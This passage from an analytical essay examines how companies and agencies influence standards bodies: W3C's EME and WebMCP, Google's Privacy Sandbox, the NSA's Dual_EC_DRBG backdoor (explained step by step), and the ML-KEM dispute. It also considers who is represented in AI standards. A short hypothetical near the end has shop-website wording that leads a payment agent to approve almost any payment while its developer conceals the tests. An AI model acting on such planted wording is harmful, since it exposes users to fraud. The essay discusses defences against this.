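But a defeat would not have taken EME out of browsers. Berners-Lee had argued in February 2017 that browser makers would have built it outside W3C, and that without it, film companies could push viewers into their own apps. Chrome, Internet Explorer and Safari already had the feature. Mozilla disliked copy protection on principle but had announced in 2014 that it would support EME, because Firefox users would otherwise have had to switch browsers to watch films. Even if Google, Microsoft and Netflix had had no seats at W3C, people would probably have watched the same films through the same modules.

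Their seats mattered more for the promise not to sue researchers. Nobody outside W3C could have made that promise a condition of EME, and companies that would have had to sign it helped to defeat it. They had spent years getting W3C's approval for something they could ship without it, which suggests that they valued the approval. They might still have refused to give up the right to sue in exchange for it, in which case W3C would have lost EME and researchers would have been no safer.

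### Google's replacement for cookies

Chrome's market share had helped EME, but it helped Google much less with its Privacy Sandbox. In January 2020 Google announced that Chrome would stop supporting third-party cookies, which advertising companies use to follow people from site to site. Safari and Firefox were already blocking most of them. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so it proposed replacing the cookies with new browser features.

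One of these, Topics, inferred a person's interests, such as cooking or travel, from their recent browsing and gave advertisers a few of them instead of a record of the sites visited. Apple and Mozilla opposed it. In January 2023 W3C's Technical Architecture Group, the committee that reviews proposals for their effect on the web as a whole, said it did not want Topics to proceed. Google turned the feature on in Chrome that July anyway. The unsuccessful review kept Topics from becoming a standard, but most of the world's desktop users still got it through Chrome.

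The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was a bigger obstacle for Google. Removing third-party cookies would have hurt rival advertising companies more than Google, which collects a lot of data about people signed in to its own services. Google therefore made legally binding commitments, which the CMA accepted in February 2022. These allowed the CMA to oversee the design, development and introduction of the new tools (CMA, 2022). Google could not design the tools to favour its own advertising business, and had to wait at least 60 days before removing cookies so that the CMA could raise concerns.

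The removal never happened. Google repeatedly postponed it, and in July 2024 said it would ask users to choose instead. In April 2025 it also dropped the plan for a separate prompt, according to the timeline in the CMA's *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes*. The CMA released Google from its commitments in October 2025. On the same day, Google retired several tools, including Topics and its tool for auctioning adverts inside the browser, according to AdExchanger's *Google Pulls The Plug On Topics, PAAPI*.

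Google wrote the specifications, controlled the most widely used browser and had far more engineers on the project than any critic. It could put the tools in Chrome, but it could not make advertisers prefer them to cookies. Criteo, an advertising company that depended on cookies, estimated in 2024 that publishers would lose about 60% of their Chrome advertising revenue if Google removed cookies. Criteo had an obvious interest in a high figure, but publishers also wanted to keep the revenue.

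Google's market share let it ship features that other browser makers rejected, but it also gave the CMA grounds to intervene. Apple and Mozilla had blocked third-party cookies in their browsers without facing a similar investigation, probably because neither sold advertising across the web on Google's scale. CMA (2025) said that without its oversight Google's original plan could have weakened competition and harmed consumers. The CMA's aim, like that of American antitrust law, was to protect competition, so it might have ignored a weak payment rule that all the large companies liked.

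### WebMCP and the companies at both ends

The same kind of conflict has now arisen over AI agents. To use a website, an agent normally has to look at the page, work out what each button does, click, and look again. WebMCP, a proposed browser feature, would let the page give the agent a list of tools, much as an MCP server does. An airline's page might offer a tool called "search_flights". With the customer already logged in, the agent would send the dates and airports, and the page would run its own code and return the results.

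Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP* (2026) describes two ways to build a tool. A developer can write it in JavaScript (the imperative method) or add labels to an ordinary HTML form (the declarative method). Despite the name, neither uses the Model Context Protocol itself. The tools run in the page instead of on a server.

Independent developers had similar ideas before the large companies took them up. One of those developers, Jason McGhee, has since deferred to W3C's version, according to notes by a W3C Community Group. Google and Microsoft brought the work to W3C's Web Machine Learning Community Group. In February 2026 the group's chair appointed the first three editors, Brandon Walderman of Microsoft and Khushal Sagar and Dominic Farolino of Google. W3C (2026) records the decision but no vote. The draft is not a W3C standard or on track to become one, according to the group's *WebMCP*. The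 group wants to move it to a formal working group, which would need a new charter. Each W3C member would have one vote on the matter, according to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026).

Apple's browser team publicly opposed the proposal on 11 June, according to *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (2026). In its reasons, quoted by Grigsby (2026) in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, the team wrote that "An agent acting on a user's behalf is, in effect, assistive technology", like a screen reader, and should use a site as the person would. If an agent cannot identify what a button does, a blind person's screen reader may not be able to either. Clearer HTML would help both, while a separate list of tools helps only the agent. The team also noted that nothing guarantees a tool matches its description.

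Farolino replied that Apple's own assistant, Siri, operates Mac apps through a very similar list of actions, even though those apps are unusually accessible. He added that sites in the public trial had registered imperative tools about 172 million times and declarative ones only about 20,000 times, which he took as a sign that developers want the imperative method. But a page registers its tools whenever it loads, so the count depends heavily on traffic to a few large sites. Shopify is adding tools to many of the shops it hosts, so its decision alone could account for much of the 172 million.

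Idan Levin, whose company also works on WebMCP, cited its benchmark. In it, agents that operated the ordinary page used about five to ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as agents using WebMCP, and took four to five times as long. This is good evidence that WebMCP is more efficient than today's pages, but it does not settle Apple's argument, which is about pages with better HTML.

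W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the record of the Technical Architecture Group's review of WebMCP, shows that the proposal's critics have seats too. Marcos Cáceres, who works for Apple, opened the review on the day that Apple's position appeared, and Farolino complained that the WebMCP team had not been ready. Cáceres, who had also contributed to Apple's objection, told colleagues that the proposal was "very bad". He was one of several reviewers, and some disagreed with him. Christian Liebel liked the design, and Hadley Beeman thought that agents would get something of the kind whether or not the group approved. Cáceres answered that WebMCP was only one of many possible solutions.

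By September the members disagreed enough that Liebel suggested reporting no consensus. The interim comment he posted on 26 October acknowledged that WebMCP had value but listed concerns for its authors to address before it ships. Sites might develop functions that only agents can reach. Site authors might also lose their reason to keep pages accessible, so some members wanted the declarative method finished before the imperative one shipped. The group suggested a new name, perhaps "Tools".

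Chrome has moved faster. Its team asked on 15 May to begin a public trial and needed only one Chromium reviewer's approval, which came on 18 May. *Intent to Experiment* (Chromestatus, 2026) estimated that the feature would reach all users in version 157, the one after the trial ends, and rated the risk from other browsers not adopting it as low. Southern (2026) reported in *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare put WebMCP into live products in the summer. Nabors (2026), in *Google and OpenAI Want Your Site to Talk to Agents*, described a joint campaign to get developers to use it while its interface was still changing. On 5 November the unofficial guide *WebMCP* still listed Chrome and Edge as running trials, ChatGPT's desktop app as supporting the feature, and the positions of Firefox and Safari as under discussion.

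The backers of WebMCP make both the browsers that can support it and the AI agents that can use it. Google can add it to Chrome and have Gemini call the tools, Microsoft can do the same with Edge and Copilot, and ChatGPT's desktop app has a built-in browser. They only have to persuade websites, and a site that adds tools can expect agents to use them immediately. Google lacked this advantage when it tried to replace cookies with the Privacy Sandbox, because it needed advertisers to accept the change and they were content with what they had.

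Controlling both ends also affects how the tools work. An agent chooses a tool by reading its description in ordinary language. A developer who writes "find cheap flights" will probably test it with Gemini and ChatGPT, and may never discover that a smaller company's model misreads it. Cáceres raised this danger, and the W3C group noted in its comment that success depends on the model. This could happen even if nobody at Google wrote anything unfair into the specification.

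But Google has responded to the objections. It is working with Mozilla on changes to the interface, and in October Farolino asked the Technical Architecture Group to delay its verdict until Mozilla had updated its position. The review carries a label saying that the proposal lacks support from multiple browser engines, and Farolino thought Mozilla's backing might remove it. Apple also has leverage, because in most countries it requires every browser on the iPhone to use its engine. As long as Apple refuses to support WebMCP, it will not be built into Chrome on most iPhones.

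### What statistical studies find

Case studies tend to pick out the disputes that went badly. Economists have studied larger numbers of decisions, mostly about communications standards, but none of their studies covers AI. In *Technological Choice in Voluntary Standards Committees* (1990), Martin Weiss and Marvin Sirbu examined committees' choices between competing technologies. The side with larger companies tended to win, as did the side that submitted more written contributions. Market power helped a technology's supporters when they bought such products, but did not help significantly when they sold them.

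The result on written contributions fits the earlier worry that a developer can pay for more drafts and faster replies than a small bank can. But it is hard to treat as proof of control, because a company with more engineers may also have the better design, and a company that expects to win has more reason to contribute.

Timothy Simcoe and David Waguespack avoided part of this problem in *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011). The IETF announced new drafts by email with their authors' names, but at busy times it replaced some names with "et al." Whether a well-known author's name appeared therefore depended partly on how many drafts arrived, which was unrelated to the quality of the work. The researchers compared what happened to drafts by high-status authors, such as people who had chaired working groups, when those authors' names were visible and when they were hidden.

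One study found that visible author names could explain up to three-quarters of the gap in publication between high-status authors and others. The effect disappeared among drafts that had already passed a first screening and received closer scrutiny. A known name seems to get people to read a proposal, but to matter much less once they have read it carefully. The study measured the standing of individuals, but a company that collects chair posts can still benefit because its engineers acquire that standing. A working group could reduce the advantage by making sure somebody reads every draft.

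In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) studied why the IETF took longer and longer to agree on standards as the internet became a business in the 1990s. He compared documents meant to become standards with informational ones, which companies had less reason to fight over, and linked the growing delay to commercial conflict between participants. Delay benefits companies that profit from having no rule, like the advertisers in the Do Not Track talks, but a count of who won would not show this kind of influence.

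### What a committee can take away

Limits on votes would have changed little in these four cases. Microsoft had no vote at ISO. W3C already gave Google one vote on EME, the same as EFF. Google's cookie replacements never reached a final vote, and WebMCP has not reached one yet. Browser makers could also leave a body whose decisions they disliked, as they showed by moving HTML to WHATWG.

Disclosure would have done more in Sweden. A rule like the one IEEE had already imposed on 802.20 would have required the newcomers to say before the vote whether Microsoft had asked them to join. Choosing editors from more companies than the two that started a project would also reduce the control a seat gives, because editors decide which wording others must argue to change. W3C could ask for a wider choice of editors when it writes WebMCP's new charter.

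A standards body can also withhold its endorsement, and its leverage depends on what the endorsement would give a standard's backers. ISO's endorsement gave Microsoft access to government customers, so ISO could have demanded more in return. W3C's endorsement gave the backers of EME respectability, but W3C granted it without securing the promise to researchers. Google wants W3C to endorse WebMCP partly because that would help persuade Mozilla and cautious websites. W3C can use this to press for an accessible declarative method, but only until Chrome turns the feature on for everyone. After that, sites will write their tools for Chrome's version, and a later W3C standard that differed from it would break them.

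## Can an open process guard against a distrusted participant?

Google and Microsoft were open about what they wanted from W3C and ISO. An intelligence agency is harder to deal with because it may back a design for reasons it cannot admit. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects American government communications and also breaks into other people's, so its engineers could recommend an algorithm they know is weak. Open standards bodies hope that if anyone can read the drafts and see who is arguing for what, someone will notice a bad design.

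### What the IETF refuses to standardise

In 1999 the question of wiretapping came up in an IETF working group. Many governments require phone companies to let the police listen to calls, and the IETF had to decide whether its standards should support this. ICIR, an internet research centre in California, quotes a Wired report that the debate took four months and thousands of messages.

The IETF (2000) announced in May 2000 that it would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. Wiretapping laws vary by country, and the IETF thought that bodies with authority in a single jurisdiction were better suited to the task. It also argued that messages cross networks in many countries, so users are best served when everyone knows as much as possible about how secure a connection is.

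This policy restricted a type of feature but let anyone take part, including people who worked for the police or the NSA. US restrictions on Huawei, by contrast, applied to the company whatever its engineers proposed. The IETF also still let people publish wiretapping designs so that outsiders could examine them. In 2004 it published a document describing Cisco's design, for information and not as a standard.

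The IETF took a stronger position after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents in 2013 about the agency's mass surveillance. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) sets out the IETF's view that mass surveillance is a technical attack, regardless of who is watching or why, and that protocol designers should make it harder where possible. A working group must be able to explain how it took surveillance into account, though it does not have to defeat it.

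Neither policy helps much against an agency that never mentions surveillance and proposes something that looks like ordinary engineering.

### A random number generator with a hidden key

Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In the early 2000s the NSA promoted a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. The standard prints both points. It is easy to multiply a point by a number to get another point on the curve, but nobody knew a practical way to work out the number from the two points.

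The generator holds a secret number, *s*, and repeats two steps:

1. It multiplies Q by *s* and outputs 240 of the 256 bits of the new point's horizontal coordinate.
2. It multiplies P by *s*, and that point's horizontal coordinate becomes the new *s*.

Suppose the person who chose the points first picked a number *d* and then set P = *d*Q. When this person sees an output, only 16 bits of the coordinate are missing, so there are 65,536 possibilities to try. Each one that fits the curve gives a candidate for the point *s*Q. Multiplying the right candidate by *d* gives

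*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

and *s*P is the point that supplies the new *s*. The next output shows which candidate was right. From then on, the holder of *d* can predict everything the generator produces. Nobody else can do this, or tell from P and Q whether anyone has *d*.

The designers could have ruled this out by deriving Q from a public phrase with a hash function, since nobody could then have started from *d*. In 2004 John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, asked where Q had come from. A member of the drafting committee replied that it was essentially the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected generating it another way, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly.

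ISO published a standard containing the generator in 2005, and NIST did the same in 2006. The New York Times later reported, based on leaked memos, that the NSA had pushed the standard at ISO and eventually become its sole editor.

In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained at a cryptography conference what someone who knew *d* could do. They did not accuse anyone of knowing it. The security writer Bruce Schneier brought their finding to a wider audience that November. NIST still included the generator in a new edition in 2012.

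Many cryptographers were not alarmed, partly because NIST's standard offered three other generators, all much faster, and they assumed that nobody would choose this one. But RSA Security had made it the default in a widely used software library. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million under a contract that covered the default setting. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

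Independent experts found the generator's problem in the published text in 2007, but NIST did not have to answer them. It acted only after newspapers reported on Snowden's leaked documents in September 2013, advising people within days to stop using the generator. It dropped the generator in 2014.

Others could also exploit the weakness. In 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed that someone had tampered with its firewall code. Researchers found that an intruder had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012, which would have let anyone who knew the matching *d* read customers' traffic.

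An outside panel told NIST in 2014 to strengthen its own cryptographic staff so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST adopted new procedures in 2016 that emphasised openness and transparency. Later that year it invited cryptographers around the world to submit encryption methods that could withstand a quantum computer, and researchers spent years publicly trying to break the entries.

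### An NSA employee as chair

In December 2013 Trevor Perrin, a cryptographic engineer, asked for Kevin Igoe, an NSA employee, to be removed as co-chair of the Crypto Forum Research Group. The group advises IETF working groups on cryptography and is part of the IETF's sister organisation, the Internet Research Task Force. Perrin objected to Igoe's conduct as well as his employer. He said Igoe had let an IETF working group believe that the researchers were satisfied with Dragonfly, when several of them had criticised it. Dragonfly is a method by which two devices that share a password can agree on a key.

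Lars Eggert, who chaired the Internet Research Task Force, refused in January 2014 to remove the chair of a research group. He argued that a group's chair has little more influence over the technical work than any other participant, and that an open organisation should not remove people because of who employs them.

The second reason is a good one for letting NSA staff contribute, because other participants can check a contributor's argument whatever the motive behind it. But a chair also tells outsiders what the group thinks, and they may act on that without reading the discussion, so a chair who understates a disagreement can do harm, even by honest mistake. In 2019 researchers found that Wi-Fi equipment using Dragonfly leaked information about passwords through small differences in timing, a danger that critics had raised in the research group. Nobody has shown that the NSA wanted this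 weakness, and the NSA did not design Dragonfly.

Eggert's first reason is weaker for IETF working groups, because they do write standards and their chairs decide whether there is rough consensus. These groups would lose little by not letting a distrusted organisation's staff serve as chairs, because the staff could still submit drafts and argue for them.

### ISO's rejection of Simon and Speck

In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices such as sensors. American delegates then asked a joint ISO and IEC committee to add them to its standard for lightweight encryption. Experts from several countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, were suspicious after the Dual_EC_DRBG affair. They asked how the NSA had designed the ciphers, which attacks it had tested them against, and why it thought the safety margin was large enough.

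At first the NSA gave hardly any reasons. In 2017 it published some design notes, which critics considered incomplete. It also offered to withdraw the weaker versions. The committee ended the project in April 2018.

Nobody had published an attack that broke the full ciphers, but the delegates decided that the NSA had to justify its design and that an inadequate answer was reason enough to reject it. They may have turned down two good ciphers, since both were fast on cheap hardware. But refusing was easier because the committee's standard already contained other ciphers. ISO's voting rules also helped, because the United States had one vote no matter how many experts the NSA could supply.

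Implementers refused too. Google had planned to use Speck on cheap Android phones, and its engineers had added the cipher to Linux, but Google dropped the plan after criticism and designed a replacement. But in 2018 another ISO and IEC committee, which deals with identification tags, published standards for using both ciphers. A sponsor can therefore take a proposal rejected by a committee of cryptographers to another committee with fewer of them.

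### Post-quantum encryption without a backup

The latest dispute involving the NSA concerns TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on a secret key. For years they did this with elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. Someone could record traffic now and decrypt it once such a computer exists. In August 2024 NIST standardised a replacement from its competition, called ML-KEM. Its security relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

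Cryptographers have studied these lattice problems for less time than elliptic curves, so many prefer a hybrid. It combines the results of both methods, and an attacker has to break both. In August 2026 the IETF published its hybrid standard, *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, edited by Kwiatkowski and Stebila (2026). The dispute is over another document, which describes how to use ML-KEM alone, as the NSA requires for American national security systems.

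The main opponent of using ML-KEM alone is Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who designed X25519, the elliptic-curve half of the most common hybrid. He also helped design a competitor that lost to ML-KEM at NIST, so he is not neutral, but his argument is easy to check. A browser using the common hybrid sends 1,184 bytes for ML-KEM and 32 more for X25519, so the backup makes that message less than 3% longer. Supporters reply that one method is simpler to run and certify than two, and that some products already use ML-KEM alone.

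The TLS working group adopted the draft in April 2025. By Bernstein's count, 22 people supported adoption and seven opposed it. The seven included Stephen Farrell, who had co-written the IETF's policy on mass surveillance. In *WG Adoption Call for ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*, Bernstein argued that publishing the document to suit NSA purchasing would violate that policy.

### Bernstein's appeals

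In June 2025 Bernstein (2025), in *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft*, told the IETF's security area directors that the chairs had been wrong to declare consensus. On 1 October the IESG (2025), the IETF's steering group, found no process failures in how the directors had dealt with him, but declined to rule on the adoption itself. Bernstein appealed again, and the IESG answered on 31 October. A review it requested then found, as the chairs had, that there was rough consensus. The Internet Architecture Board, which hears appeals against the IESG, answered another of his appeals in January 2026 and denied a further one in June.

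Appeals at the IETF sometimes succeed. The TLS working group's chairs reported in *TLS WG Update* (2025) that a draft on SLH-DSA, a post-quantum digital signature method, stopped being a working group document because of a successful appeal. The IESG also accepted an appeal about "censorship of dissent" even though it contained a legal notice that broke IETF rules, because the IESG said it wanted the community to have somewhere to appeal.

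A working group normally holds one last call on a document, but the TLS group held three (Ivezic, 2026, *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*). The chairs found no consensus after the first call, in late 2025, and opened a second in February 2026 and a third on 24 June. On his website, cr.yp.to (2026), Bernstein compared the chairs to referees who hide the scoreboard and order a replay.

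Both sides brought in new people for the third call. According to cr.yp.to (2026), Mike Jenkins of the NSA posted in support, though he had never written to the group's list before. On the same page, Bernstein asked his readers to join the list and object. One participant in a mailing list discussion, *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, replied that Jenkins regularly came to IETF meetings and that the chairs were free to ignore dozens of people who had joined in July to object. Peter Gutmann (2026) wrote in the same discussion that the IETF was voting, whatever it called the process, and that both sides had tried to stack the vote.

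This is close to Resnick's example of the engineer with a hundred recruits, except that the recruits came from two directions. The chairs handled it sensibly up to a point. On 19 July co-chair Joseph Salowey declared rough consensus to publish. He said that counting alone could not establish consensus, and put support at "roughly 7/10" among people who were already taking part or had shown expertise. An official at the European Commission asked how the chairs had reached that figure and weighed the responses. Salowey replied that they would not release further detailed analysis. Ivezic thought that the group had reached a defensible answer but that the chairs should have shown how they chose the experts and why they considered the main objections answered. The power to make those judgments is what made a chair from the NSA worrying in 2013, and nobody outside can check how the chairs used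 it here.

cr.yp.to's *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026) counts 82 opponents and names six NSA employees among the supporters. Ivezic reports that supporters outnumbered opponents, so if Bernstein's figure is right, the six made up less than a tenth of the supporters and did not decide the result. Bernstein also points out that Sean Turner, another of the chairs, is an officer of Akayla, a small consulting firm where one of the six also works. This does not show that Turner was biased. But under the rules IEEE imposed on its 802.20 group, both men would have had to declare the connection at every meeting.

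Bernstein goes too far when he counts employees of Google, Comcast and Cloudflare as working for defence contractors, because that standard would bar most of the engineers who run the internet from judging appeals.

### What open review changed

The three calls did improve the document. Muhammad Usama Sardar, who had asked for a formal security analysis, said that a later draft resolved his technical objections. Jacob Appelbaum noticed a subtler problem. In ML-KEM one computer picks a random value and the other recovers it, so the second computer sees raw output from the first one's random number generator. If that generator were Dual_EC_DRBG, the holder of *d* would need this output to exploit it. An earlier version of ML-KEM scrambled the value with a hash function, but NIST removed that step because it expected people to use approved generators. The editors added a warning that cites research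 on attacking TLS through Dual_EC_DRBG.

The document is also weaker than a standard. The IETF would publish it for information only, as it did with Cisco's wiretapping design, and mark it to show that the IETF has not said whether the method is suitable. In the same mailing list discussion, a supporter of publication argued that critics misrepresented the proposal, since the hybrid remained the recommended option. Tanja Lange, a cryptographer who opposed publication, expected people to treat the document as an endorsement anyway. Dual_EC_DRBG supports her point, since it too was only one option until RSA made it a default.

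In other ways ML-KEM looks much less suspicious. Its nearest equivalent to P and Q is a table of numbers that the software generates from a hash function for each key, so nobody could have chosen the numbers in advance to hide a weakness. The NSA also wants ML-KEM used to protect American secrets, which would be reckless if it knew of a flaw that others might find. These are good reasons to doubt that the NSA is sabotaging TLS, but the argument for keeping a backup holds even if everyone involved is honest.

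The IESG's *Last Call* (2026) invited final comments from the whole IETF until 13 August. The IESG (2026) had not approved the document by 25 August, although it had approved a similar one on post-quantum signatures for TLS in July. The announcements that the IETF (2026) sent between 5 and 18 November included no decision on the document.

Events in December 2026 made both sides' arguments look different. AI companies had privately told the US government about weaknesses in some cryptography already in use, and on 2 December the NSA told the owners of classified systems to move faster to post-quantum methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST's statement the next day named no algorithms. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's advice that ordinary computers might be able to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves.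 If so, the classical half of many hybrids offers less protection than people thought, though a hybrid should still be at least as hard to break as ML-KEM alone. The discovery also supports Bernstein's general point that a trusted algorithm can fail with little warning.

### When the secret is about a model

On 30 November Anthropic had published separate research on lattices, and within days outside cryptographers judged that it did not threaten cryptography in use. They could not assess the unpublished findings, and Soghoian understands that the people who know about those findings are sworn to secrecy. An engineer at an AI company could therefore take part in a working group, know that one of the options was weak, and not be free to say so. Until recently, this concern was mainly about intelligence agencies.

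In agent standards, the secrets will be more ordinary facts about how a developer's models behave. Suppose a developer proposes that an agent should ask its user only about payments it considers unusual. The developer's private tests have shown that certain wording on a shop's website makes the agent treat almost any payment as normal. Independent experts could read the proposed rule for months without finding this problem, because it lies in the model's behavior. By contrast, Shumow and Ferguson could find the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG because the standard contained everything except the secret number *d*.

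Demanding reasons would work better, since the ISO delegates rejected Simon and Speck without having to find a flaw. The committee could ask for the tests behind the payment rule and reject the rule if the developer kept them private. But a developer could run many tests and submit only the favorable results. NIST could have addressed a similar problem by requiring a Q that nobody had been free to choose. Likewise, a committee could draw its test scenarios at random from a large public collection after the developer submitted a fixed version of the model. The developer might train on the whole collection, but if the scenarios were varied enough, this would mostly teach the agent to be careful.

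The committee could also ask the developer's representative what the company knows, but the representative may not know. The IETF's patent rule has the same gap, because it covers only what participants know themselves. A stronger rule would require a senior company officer to sign a statement listing the failures the company had found that bear on the proposal. Outsiders could rarely check the statement when the company made it. But a false statement would give a court or regulator something to act on if the internal tests later came out, as the cigarette makers' memos did.

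Refusing a proposal works even if nobody learns the secret, as long as there is an alternative. The ISO committee had other ciphers, and TLS users have the hybrid. If a committee refused a developer's payment rule and had no rule of its own, the developer's agents would keep making payments without one.

The committee could instead copy the hybrid and require both the agent's own approval step and the bank's direct check with the customer. A fraudulent shop would then have to get past both, and the bank's check would work even if the developer had hidden everything it knew about its model.

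## Who is missing, and does it matter for legitimacy?

A bank can require its own check on an AI agent's payments because the money passes through it. Its customers have no similar leverage over an AI developer, and few would hear that a committee was deciding how much an agent may spend without asking. Some people think a standard lacks legitimacy if the people it affects had no part in it, even if it protects them well. Others think people judge a standard by its results and care little who wrote it.

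### Whom agent standards affect

Customers are the largest group that rarely attends. Website owners are slightly better represented, since large publishers have joined the IETF's AI Preferences group, but someone who runs a recipe site alone is unlikely to spend three days discussing how to define "search". Small developers have to accept changes that suit bigger ones, as when MCP's maintainers removed sessions.

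Workers may want things that neither the developer nor its customer wants. Suppose a standard requires an AI agent to log every action. An auditor could use the log to trace a mistaken payment, but an employer could also use it to reconstruct a clerk's day minute by minute. A trade unionist on the committee would probably ask who may read the log and how long the employer may keep it.

Countries without large AI companies have their own concerns. A payment protocol designed for people with bank cards would suit the United States better than Kenya, where people often pay by phone. Kenya has as many votes at ISO as the United States, but it also needs experts who can spot the problem while the draft is still easy to change. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), civil society groups, small companies and many delegations from poorer countries lack the money and time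 to take part, while staff of the largest technology companies attend for up to 80 hours a week. That figure presumably combines the hours of several people, and being able to send several people is an advantage.

### Should people accept a standard because it works?

Fritz Scharpf's idea of output legitimacy gives the best defence of a small committee. Nobody can take part in every decision that affects them, and people accept many decisions because an institution solves a problem they could not solve alone. Few people who ride in a lift know which engineers wrote its safety standard. Companies are also free to ignore most standards. If thousands of programmers choose MCP when they could have chosen something else, they have endorsed it more directly than a delegate could for them.

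But programmers can consent only for themselves. A shopper does not choose the protocol behind an agent, and may not know that it exists.

The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli made a broader reply in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), their study of the private bodies that write many international rules. They argued that standards produce winners and losers, so a committee often chooses between interests as well as designs. On this view, whether a standard works depends on whose interests are considered. The ISO cigarette test, for example, worked much better for manufacturers than for smokers.

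Vivien Schmidt, who studies EU politics, added the idea of throughput legitimacy, which depends on how openly, fairly and competently an institution makes decisions after hearing from people. She argued that good results can make up for limited participation, but that a secretive or biased process makes people doubt both the results and the participation.

The argument from results is strongest where everyone wants the same thing, such as a connection that does not drop. It is much weaker for the payment rule, because a busy shopper and a victim of fraud may want opposite limits, and no test can show which is right. The EU's AI Act raises many questions of this kind, such as how much risk of unfair treatment is acceptable. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) concluded that neither the Act nor the technical standards were likely to answer them. Most of the experts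 consulted for the paper saw prohibitive barriers to civil society taking part in the standards work.

### The rule that end users come first

The Internet Architecture Board, which advises the IETF on long-term technical questions, proposed in August 2020 that IETF decisions should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties (Nottingham, *The Internet is for End Users*, RFC 8890).

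The definition of an end user covers people whose activities a standard supports, even indirectly. For example, the end users of a protocol for managing routers are the people on the network, not its administrators. The definition also covers some people who are not using the system, such as someone in a photograph or someone who walks into a room full of sensors. In the payments committee, the bank's customers would clearly count, and so might a person whose stolen card an agent had used.

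Nottingham's approach would help the consumer group that objected to a $50 limit but had no bug to demonstrate. Its complaint alone would not prove that the limit harms users, but the working group would have to discuss whether it does. If users' interests conflicted with the developer's, the working group would have to lean towards the users.

The developer would reply that users hate interruptions and might produce data showing that most of them approve every request without reading it. The consumer group would answer that this is why the limit should be low. RFC 8890 says whose interests should win, but not who is right about those interests. Nottingham admitted the IETF has no special insight into what is good for end users. He wanted the IETF to go to affected people through their own conferences and organisations instead of expecting them to join a mailing list. He also thought civil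 society groups should be a main channel for reaching users, although these groups do not necessarily represent users.

The RIPE Labs article *The Internet is for empowerment of end users* argued for working with end users, whereas the board had written only about working for them. RIPE is the European internet operators' community.

Publishers and readers can both be end users under RFC 8890, so the rule doesn't settle the AI Preferences group's dispute over assistants that summarise recipes. In such cases, Nottingham advises minimising the harm to either side. The designers of HTML5, whose principles influenced him, had a more detailed ranking, with users first, followed by website authors, browser makers and specification writers. Under that ranking, a site owner's problems with WebMCP would come before Google's convenience.

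Neither ranking is binding. RFC 8890 is an informational document that records the agreement of the board, not of the whole IETF, and a chair could ignore it without breaking any rule.

### Two counts of the EU's AI committee

Attendance is best documented at CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act, but people still disagree about who attends. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members, mainly using LinkedIn, and found that 55% came from corporations or consultancies. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, 13 came from civil society, and 29 belonged to none of these groups.

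The committee then ran its own survey in spring 2025. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that, according to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission used this to answer the charge that industry dominated the committee.

The two counts are closer than they appear. If none of the 29 unclassified people worked for industry, the non-corporate share in the campaigners' count would be 65 of 143, or 45%. Also counting seven of the 24 consultants as "independents" would produce a non-corporate majority. Freelance consultants might well describe themselves as independent, whoever was paying them.

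Both methods also depend on what people say about themselves. LinkedIn probably misses some officials and academics who don't advertise their committee work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that 146 of 195 eligible participants answered the survey and warns that they may not be representative. If all 49 who didn't answer worked for industry, the non-industry share would be 38%. The committee's size is also uncertain, because CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025) put it at more than 300 experts from 24 countries in May 2025.

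Outsiders cannot tell who is missing. The Commission says that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for experts' affiliations to be published and for consultants to name their clients, as the rules for the Commission's own expert groups require. The Commission objected that those rules also require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would shut out every company that provides AI systems. That is a good reason to leave out the conflict-of-interest rule, but not to keep affiliations secret. IEEE made everyone in its 802.20 group name their employers and sponsors without expelling any company.

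The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in free access to finished standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that the ruling does not cover drafts or minutes. The European Ombudsman has since encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open. By Schmidt's reasoning, this lack of openness is the weakest part of the committee's claim to legitimacy, because it prevents even a well-balanced committee from showing outsiders that it is balanced.

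### Who votes and who writes

The head count matters less than it seems, because national bodies cast the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory looked at the few national bodies that publish their AI committees' membership.

| Committee | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 people found) | 55%, including consultancies | 16% | 9% |
| France | More than half | 18% | 4% |
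| Britain (89 members) | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |

In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 committee members came from industry, and Philips had more branches on the committee than civil society had organisations. The national figures suggest that civil society is weakest on the committees that have votes.

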